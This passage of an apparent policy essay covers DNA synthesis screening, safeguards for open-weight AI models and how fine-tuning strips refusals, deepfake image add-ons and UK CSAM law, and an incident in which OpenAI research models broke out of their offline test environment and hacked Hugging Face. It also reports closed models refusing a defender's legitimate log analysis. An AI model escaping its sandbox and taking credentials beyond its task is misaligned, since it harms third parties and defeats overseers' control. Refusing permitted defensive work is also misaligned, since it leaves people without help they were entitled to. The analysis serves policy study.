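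The supplier does not have to refuse every order that produces a match, because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. It has to consider whether the order makes sense for that customer. This check applies the general purpose criterion at the point of sale and resembles the chemist's register of poisons. DNA suppliers can make it because they can ask their customers what they are working on, whereas the designer of an encryption app cannot.

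The DNA synthesis industry began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 drew attention to the danger, and that private organisations had developed screening software by the middle of that decade. In 2024, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made screening a condition of US government research funding by requiring grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules. The May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that framework.

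The US government issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it will come fully into force in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with software that NIST has checked. NIST will also test the suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. The screening software must report suspicious orders to the authorities, so a flagged order can lead to an investigation.

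The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must generally block any job that approved screening software has not authorised. New York hopes to make 3D printers work in much the same way, but the task is easier with DNA because a synthesiser receives the exact sequence it will make. The market for synthesisers is also much smaller, and few people have one at home.

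The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover companies, private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money, or the suppliers who serve only them. A supplier that checks every order has higher costs than one that checks none, so the voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Major American suppliers have asked for a law that binds all their competitors. In June 2026 some of their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

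A Republican and a Democratic senator had already introduced a bill to this effect in January. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Until a law passes, a future president could rewrite the screening policy without asking Congress.

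The European Commission has also included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get. If it became expensive or hard to get, the controls would hinder ordinary research, which is also what critics fear from the funding rules.

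Scientists have received this policy better than the one on research, perhaps because a delayed order is a smaller burden than a cancelled project. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubts that NIST has the money to do its part. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or man-made.

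## Open model weights: what the developer chooses and what lasts after release

The developer of a closed AI model can check on its customers much as a DNA supplier can. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that ability, so it has to do what it can to limit misuse before release. It selects the training data, runs the main training, trains particular skills and refusals, picks a licence and decides whether to release the model at all. All these choices affect misuse, but some have much more lasting effects than others once strangers can alter the weights.

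### Values in a file of numbers

Pitt could make the same challenge about a weights file that he made about the drawing of the bridge. The file contains billions of numbers, and nobody can point to one that stands for caution about weapons.

Yet developers train models to treat some requests differently from others. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models trained to refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the larger model scored zero on a set of questions about biological attacks because it refused to answer them. By Kroes and van de Poel's test, these weights embody safety, because OpenAI designed them to be safe and the design works, at least when a user does nothing more than ask.

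Under Klenk's account, the answer is less flattering because it depends on what the weights make possible for particular people. Someone who can retrain gpt-oss can remove its refusals and get answers that other users can't. A burglar could similarly remove the pistol's lock, but every other pistol would stay locked, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals can publish the altered copy for everyone.

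Pitt can still say that the values belong to OpenAI. But the value claim is harder to believe about a model than about a hammer, because the model's developer has shaped how it responds to good and bad requests. How long that shaping lasts matters more for misuse.

### Leaving things out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it practises predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. A developer can try to keep a model from learning something by leaving out the text that teaches it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others were trained without documents that might have taught them about biological threats.

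The researchers filtered the documents in two steps. A simple program searched for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document with at least two of them. A small AI model then checked whether the flagged documents were about dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

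O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer got 46% of them right, so the researchers selected harder ones. When the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

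Next the researchers simulated an attack by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant to relearning the material. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Some of those safeguards also failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

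O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is a fairly small number. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can manage that can probably train for longer. They think finding good text to train on may be a bigger obstacle, since the research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information the user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Combining filtering with a later safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand a technical paper that a capable model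 could explain.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed offensive text from the training data, their models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can become rude or too obliging without any special knowledge. Their own models were small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions can't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

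OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, cutting several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where filtering didn't work. But a model can still learn a subject from half as much material, so the result is little evidence about the effect of leaving the subject out altogether. OpenAI also used a separate filter for especially hazardous material, and the comparison did not isolate its effect.

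### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works with DNA instead of language. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from every branch of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants.

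The exclusion worked at first. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the model became worse at predicting how human viruses behave, and BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that it produced only random DNA when asked to write sequences for them. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that later training can partly undo such exclusions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that these exclusions slow or deter attackers but do not stop them.

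Excluding the data from training may still be worthwhile. Here the missing data is public, so the exclusion offers weaker protection than it would if attackers had to create the data themselves. It also gives scientists working on vaccines for humans a worse model. If those scientists restore the missing ability and publish the result, they restore it for everyone else too.

### Knowledge in removable parts

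A developer could avoid this drawback by training one model with the dangerous knowledge and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. In July 2026 the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a cheaper method, GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). GRAM collects each kind of sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove.

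The researchers added small modules to every layer of an ordinary language model, with one set for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on general text adjusts the model's general weights. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. This training always adjusts the module but often leaves the general weights frozen, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. After training, the developer can delete the module and lose little else.

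Roland and colleagues compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and a score of 0.5 means it predicts only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a trial with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens with the aliens module in place. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines after the researchers removed the deadlines module, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories.

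They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so a single training run produces 16 possible models.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they usually are in practice. With labels on only half the text, the filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, because unlabelled virology papers had stayed in the general text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

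For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module, not just switch it off, because anyone with the file could switch it on again. Under one of several proposals for tiered release, the public would get the reduced model, and a vetted laboratory might use the full one through the developer's service. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of releasing them. That is a fair complaint from virologists who want to run the full model on their own computers, but it matters much less to someone who wants help with accounts or translation.

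The evidence that the deletion lasts is weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of training, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of it. In their tests, on models of up to 5 billion weights, larger models fell further behind complete models of the same size on the removed subject. But they add in a blog post that larger models were still better at that subject in absolute terms, and absolute ability is what matters to an attacker.

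Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is a likely example, since programmers need to recognise security flaws to fix them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless mentioned the method as promising for open-weight models in a statement for Anthropic that July.

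A developer could also make the missing knowledge harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and then, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. At a billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved in larger models. Medicine was a convenient test case, and few developers would want to remove it. If the method works as well on subjects they do want to remove, it could make retraining much more expensive.

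### Skills, refusals and the gpt-oss test

After pretraining, developers train a model in particular skills, such as writing software or searching the web. These skills survive release almost perfectly, because the people who download the model want to keep them. Trained refusals are the least durable, because almost anyone who has the weights can remove them cheaply. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals.

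OpenAI expected this, and before the release Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed attackers would have technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as good as they could at biology and another at hacking.

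For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. It improved much, partly because it no longer refused requests. It did very well on written questions about biological threats but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored a point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

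The hacking version barely improved. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It still scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. On simulated computer networks, which required a series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, not ignorance of hacking, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in planning and tool use. In this case, nearly all the ability an attacker could get was already in the model at release.

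OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had judged that o3 was below this threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded the same about the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI also thought the marginal risk was small because, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

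This was a more serious test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals. Wallace and colleagues also retrained only their own model and not rival open-weight models, which biased the comparison against their own model. But they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests measured steps towards an attack rather than the ability to complete one. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI set the standard and judged its own result, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

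The findings are also old for this field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a ceiling near o3's level in the summer of 2025 is no guide to what attackers can download now. For hacking, tests of the newer Chinese model GLM-5.3 are more relevant.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up across a series of releases, as they can with risky biology papers. They therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

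### The licence and the release

A licence can forbid harmful uses of a model and of altered versions of it, but it restrains only people who choose to follow it. The same is true of Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots.

Releasing the weights is the choice a developer cannot undo. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it had begun to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from one popular website more than 3 million times a month. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody use it.

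Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the same asymmetry, that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them after release. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They recommend that developers of open-weight models set stricter limits before release because developers will have few remedies afterwards. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further for an ordinary purpose.

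Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before testing, developers should specify which attackers they are testing against, including the attackers' skill, money and time. This would make results easier to compare. A safeguard that stops a lone amateur may be useless against a state laboratory, so calling a model "tamper-resistant" means little unless the developer specifies the attacker.

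Open weights are also valuable partly because they are permanent. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and can rely on the model staying the same next year. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on the same weights. Tse and colleagues list benefits like these, along with greater competition and better support for languages that large companies neglect. Nobody has found a way for a company to withdraw a released model from criminals without also being able to withdraw it from the hospital.

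### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer, several of which concern filtering training data. Developers would need filters that work in every language and on pictures as well as text, and they may not discover that a filter failed until after an expensive training run. It is also unclear whether a model could deduce dangerous facts from harmless ones. Companies rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in one model and not in another.

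The more basic difficulty is that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. At best, developers can make this so laborious that few people manage it, which is still useful, as it is with bicycle locks. But the amount of labour may fall. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker who lacks engineering skills can increasingly get an AI agent to do the engineering. The main remaining barrier would then be the cost of computing and data. A safeguard that took an expert a month to defeat in 2025 might now take a novice with a good agent much less time.

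### Guns, ciphers, gun files and weights

A gun adds force to what its user already intends but does not teach the user anything, and encryption software does little more than hide messages. A model can supply skill as well as means. It can explain a method, find the mistake when the method fails and suggest an alternative. This could attract people who had given up on an attack for lack of expertise and increase the harm each attacker does, which would raise both N and h in the formula for harm prevented.

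Models also act on instructions. A person can give an AI agent a goal and leave it to choose the steps, whereas a shooter has to pull the trigger for every shot. Latour's idea that a person and a gun form a combined agent is fairly abstract, but it describes a person using an AI agent almost literally, because the AI makes some of the decisions that lead to the harm.

The printable gun file is the closest comparison to open model weights, since people can copy both freely and the publisher can't recall either. But the Liberator file describes one weak pistol, and improving it only produces a better pistol. A single set of weights can help with fraud, hacking, chemistry and homework, and someone who removes the model's refusals keeps all its other abilities, including the ones its developer spent most of the money on.

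A gun file also leaves its user with more physical work. Someone using model weights for computer crime may need only a computer and an internet connection. But biological misuse requires materials, equipment and some practice, even with excellent instructions. DNA screening therefore remains useful even if every safeguard in the model fails, and it is probably more durable than any of them.

For regulators, weights have one advantage over encryption because a developer can leave out some dangerous knowledge and keep most of what honest people need. Developers also try to train models to refuse bad requests and answer good ones. On a closed service, these refusals can work together with checks on users and accounts. After release, anyone can remove the refusals, and the model then works the same way whatever its user's purpose, as a cipher does.

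### The reply that weights do nothing by themselves

Defenders of open release can reply that a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and that a person who uses it to commit a crime is to blame.

The reply is true and is a good reason to punish the criminal, but it doesn't show that release is harmless. A vial of anthrax in a freezer also does nothing, yet governments control who may have one. Being inert also doesn't settle whether the weights carry values. Kroes and van de Poel argue that a sea dike carries a value, though it does nothing until the water rises.

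How much the reply helps depends on how hard the model is to run. If running it took rare equipment, governments could control the equipment instead of the file, much as they can control ammunition more easily than gun files. This is partly true of the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced attackers. But such attackers can rent the computers, and many smaller models run on a single machine at home, where nobody else will know how they are being used.

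The reply also applies to the benefits, because weights on a disk don't translate letters or help researchers by themselves either. When supporters of open release count the good that users will do with a model, they treat what strangers later choose to do as a foreseeable result of publishing it. They have to treat the foreseeable crimes of other strangers the same way.

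## Image models used to make sexual images without consent

Since 2022, people have used open-weight image models to make realistic sexual pictures of women who never posed for them, and of children. This harm is already happening on a large scale, whereas much of the argument about open weights concerns crimes that have not happened yet. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a report that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake picture of a real person) involving someone at their school.

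Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that older methods of faking sexual pictures took skill and time and often gave poor results. A 15-year-old who would never have learned to edit photographs well can now produce a convincing fake of a classmate. This weakens the substitution claim, which a defender of the models might make because people could fake such pictures with photo-editing software long before 2022. In the formula for harm prevented, the change raises N, because more people are willing to try, and h − s, because the substitute is so much worse.

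### A general model and an add-on

A general image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures and can then draw anything from a teapot to a dragon. People who want something more specific often train an add-on, a small file that adjusts the general model and does nothing on its own. An add-on can teach the model a drawing style, the look of a company's new chair, or the face and body of one real person.

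People defend open image models largely by pointing to their many uses. Illustrators, advertisers and hobbyists use these models, and most of them harm nobody. This defence is weaker for an add-on trained on a named woman without her knowledge, because it has few uses and nearly all of them involve pictures she has not agreed to. Some of these pictures are harmless, such as a fan's image of an actress in a spacesuit. But the add-on's maker chose to target her specifically, whereas the general model's developer has probably never heard of her.

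In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised a use that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 95% were add-ons, and three-quarters were for sexual content. The researchers pooled the rules of seven sites to decide what counted, so the total includes legal adult pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters. They also counted different versions and copies of the same model separately.

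They then tested 170 of these models against 18 general ones, using another AI model to score the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on requests in their own speciality, while the general models averaged 3.07 across every kind of request. The small gap is weak evidence that add-ons hardly matter, because the two averages are not quite comparable and none of the scores measured likeness to a particular person, which is the purpose of an add-on that depicts one.

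The general model's developer still has some influence, for example through its choice of training data. One company removed explicit pictures from the data for its second image model. Kamachee and colleagues found that the ratio of explicit to harmless variants on the main hosting site was 0.20 for that model, compared with 0.49 for the first. Users also made far fewer variants of the second model overall, and the company could not recall the first model from users who preferred it.

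### Whom the add-ons depict

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, began with Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image models. They collected the records of every model variant that its uploader had labelled "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were add-ons. About 2,800 people had uploaded the variants, and one person had uploaded 975 of them.

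Uploaders may mislabel their models, so the researchers also examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of two leading model families, taken from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of all kinds. They judged from each variant's name and description whether its maker meant it to depict an identifiable person. They found 2,083 such variants, of which 2,008, or 96%, depicted women. Many of the women were film stars or singers, but one add-on depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

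For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures, so they can't say how many of the downloads led to sexual ones. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were labelled "sexy", and well under 1% were labelled "nude". These figures probably understate how many were meant for sexual pictures, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. The site banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them if the sample pictures were clean. The proportion of women is better evidence of what people wanted the add-ons for. If it were mainly satire or fan art, one would expect many more male politicians and footballers.

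Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none. Download counts leave out add-ons that people share privately or keep for themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, by Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), examines rewards that Civitai's users offered one another for work. Many of these offers were for an add-on instead of a finished picture. An add-on would let the person who requested it, and anyone they shared it with, make as many pictures as they liked.

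### Abuse imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation announced in October 2026 that it had found more AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. Where analysts recorded the child's age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls.

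These counts leave out videos, which have increased much faster. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) reports 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Images and videos together rose 14% to 8,029 in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). These figures imply that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025 before rising again. The foundation counts only what its analysts find, so a single large collection may change the total considerably. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery it handles, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

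Some of the children in these pictures are real and know about them. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and say whether they believe the images are fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Not all of these pictures met the legal definition of abuse, and some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

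These totals show that the images keep appearing even though British law already forbids making or possessing them, which is one reason the government decided to act against the tools as well. The totals don't show which models people used or whether those models were open.

### A British offence for purpose-built tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom. In late July 2026, the official text of the Act still listed the offence as not yet in force.

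The offence covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, including a program, a file or an online service. A general model that could produce abuse images, but that nobody designed or altered for the purpose, appears to fall outside it. Somebody who trains that model to produce them commits the offence even if they never make a picture. The law therefore leaves general tools alone, as the neutral tool argument recommends, but applies to specialised ones even before anyone misuses them. American copyright law draws a similar line in Grokster, where the company was liable because it had promoted unlawful use.

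People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A site that stores users' files gets more protection, because it is not guilty if it did not know a file was a generator and removed it promptly after finding out. This is reasonable for a site with millions of files, but it gives the site little reason to look for generators.

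The hardest cases will be models adapted for adult pornography that also produce pictures of children. A court would have to decide what the person adapted the model for, and a disclaimer in the description would prove little. Such cases may not be rare. Wang and colleagues used software to classify models on public sites, and it labeled 1,105 of them as advertising sexual content involving minors. About one in eight of the software's labels was wrong when checked against human judgments.

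The same British law also bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, and requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). In Arkansas, a 2025 law lets the attorney general sue the developer of any image technology used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". That could include the developer of a general open-weight model. The courts would then have to decide whether a filter that users can switch off counts as a reasonable safeguard.

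### What hosting sites and payment companies changed

Civitai changed its rules before either law could have forced it to. It tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025. The next month its card processor cut it off, with card payments to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai then banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors as well as new laws. A second hosting site then "temporarily" restricted sexual and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

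Users had begun saving the models as soon as they expected a ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised on a chat service and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules also forbade them. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Wang and colleagues found that users also copied a large number of models to an archive site in April, the day after Civitai changed its policy. In 2026 that archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12% of the harmful models the researchers found there.

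This is incomplete evidence for the futility claim. Hawkins and colleagues had counted over 34,000 "Celebrity" variants on Civitai a few months before the ban, so the 5,000 on Hugging Face were perhaps a seventh of them, though people may have saved others elsewhere. A host could also have removed the copies with a manageable amount of work. The archive mostly linked to files on other sites, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face.

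*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the pictures instead of the models. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Within a week, one of the largest deepfake sites closed because a service provider had dropped it. The study followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used the number of posts about other kinds of pornography to predict how many deepfake posts each site would have had without the two events. All three had more deepfake posts than predicted.

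Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than shrank. They may be right, but posting on the closed site had stopped altogether, so a rise on three other sites cannot show whether the total went up or down. On one of the three, the increase also began before either event. The data end in September 2025, months before platforms had to obey the Act's rules on removing images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor. This kept some money coming in, but paying that way is more trouble for a casual customer.

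Kamachee and colleagues reply directly to the futility claim, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They cite research in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined people could still find pirated copies. Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who are the most likely to give up when an easy source disappears. So p may be close to zero for the enthusiasts who archived Civitai's models and much larger for a boy with a grudge against a classmate. Nobody seems to have measured p for the second group, which is the value that matters most to the classmate.

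### The same harm from a closed service

Grok is a closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. In late December 2025, people began using its picture-editing feature on a large scale to make sexual images of others without their consent. They did not need to download a model or find an add-on. At the peak, on 8 January 2026, a researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. Kamachee and colleagues cite this figure to show that closed models can also be badly misused.

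The harm resulted from what xAI allowed Grok to do. Keeping a model closed gives its developer the means to prevent this harm, and xAI made poor use of them. By contrast, when OpenAI released a closed image model in 2022, it filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked requests that named celebrities and checked the finished images. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

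The closed design did make it easier to respond, because X and Apple could each affect every user of the service or the app at once. X limited some of the images after a public outcry, though NBC News reported that Grok would still make them. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to another NBC report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026).

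Grok also shows a gap in laws aimed at purpose-built tools. It answers questions and writes computer code, and xAI did not build it to make abuse images, so the British offence would probably not cover it. Britain deals with chatbots separately, by requiring them to protect users from illegal content. The same gap could appear with open-weight models. As general models get better at working from a single photograph, fewer people will need an add-on to make a sexual picture of a particular woman, so a ban on add-ons will prevent less of the harm.

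## GLM-5.3: attackers and defenders with the same model

Computer security is a better test of the defence claim than image models are, because a girl can't protect herself from a sexual deepfake by making one of her own. A model that can find software flaws is useful both to criminals who want to break in and to owners who want to fix them first. Since the summer of 2026, both have been able to download very capable models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

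### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site that had hosted the models Civitai banned. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

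Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading closed models through their developers' services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had published in June, on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

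At that point Hugging Face did not know which model the intruder had used, and wrongly suggested either a closed model that somebody had tricked into helping or an open-weight model without restrictions. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability, so it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for the public. The models were meant to solve a set of hacking problems without access to the open internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that kept them offline, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them.

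The attacker and the defender therefore used different models. The attacker's were closed, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped the attack, but it would have slowed the investigation. This is a point in favour of open models, though a fairly narrow one, because GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the break-in and did not prevent it.

Closed developers can also remove much of the obstacle that Hugging Face faced. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted security teams use its models' hacking abilities. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says its experience is not a reason to oppose safeguards on closed services. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

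Some defenders can follow that advice more easily than others. One reader commented under the report that a small organisation could not afford the hardware, and another replied that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2. The organisation would still need someone who could set them up during an attack.

Punishing misuse doesn't fit this case well, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The useful remedies were for OpenAI to carry out, and its later technical report describes tighter network controls and closer monitoring of its research systems.

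### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

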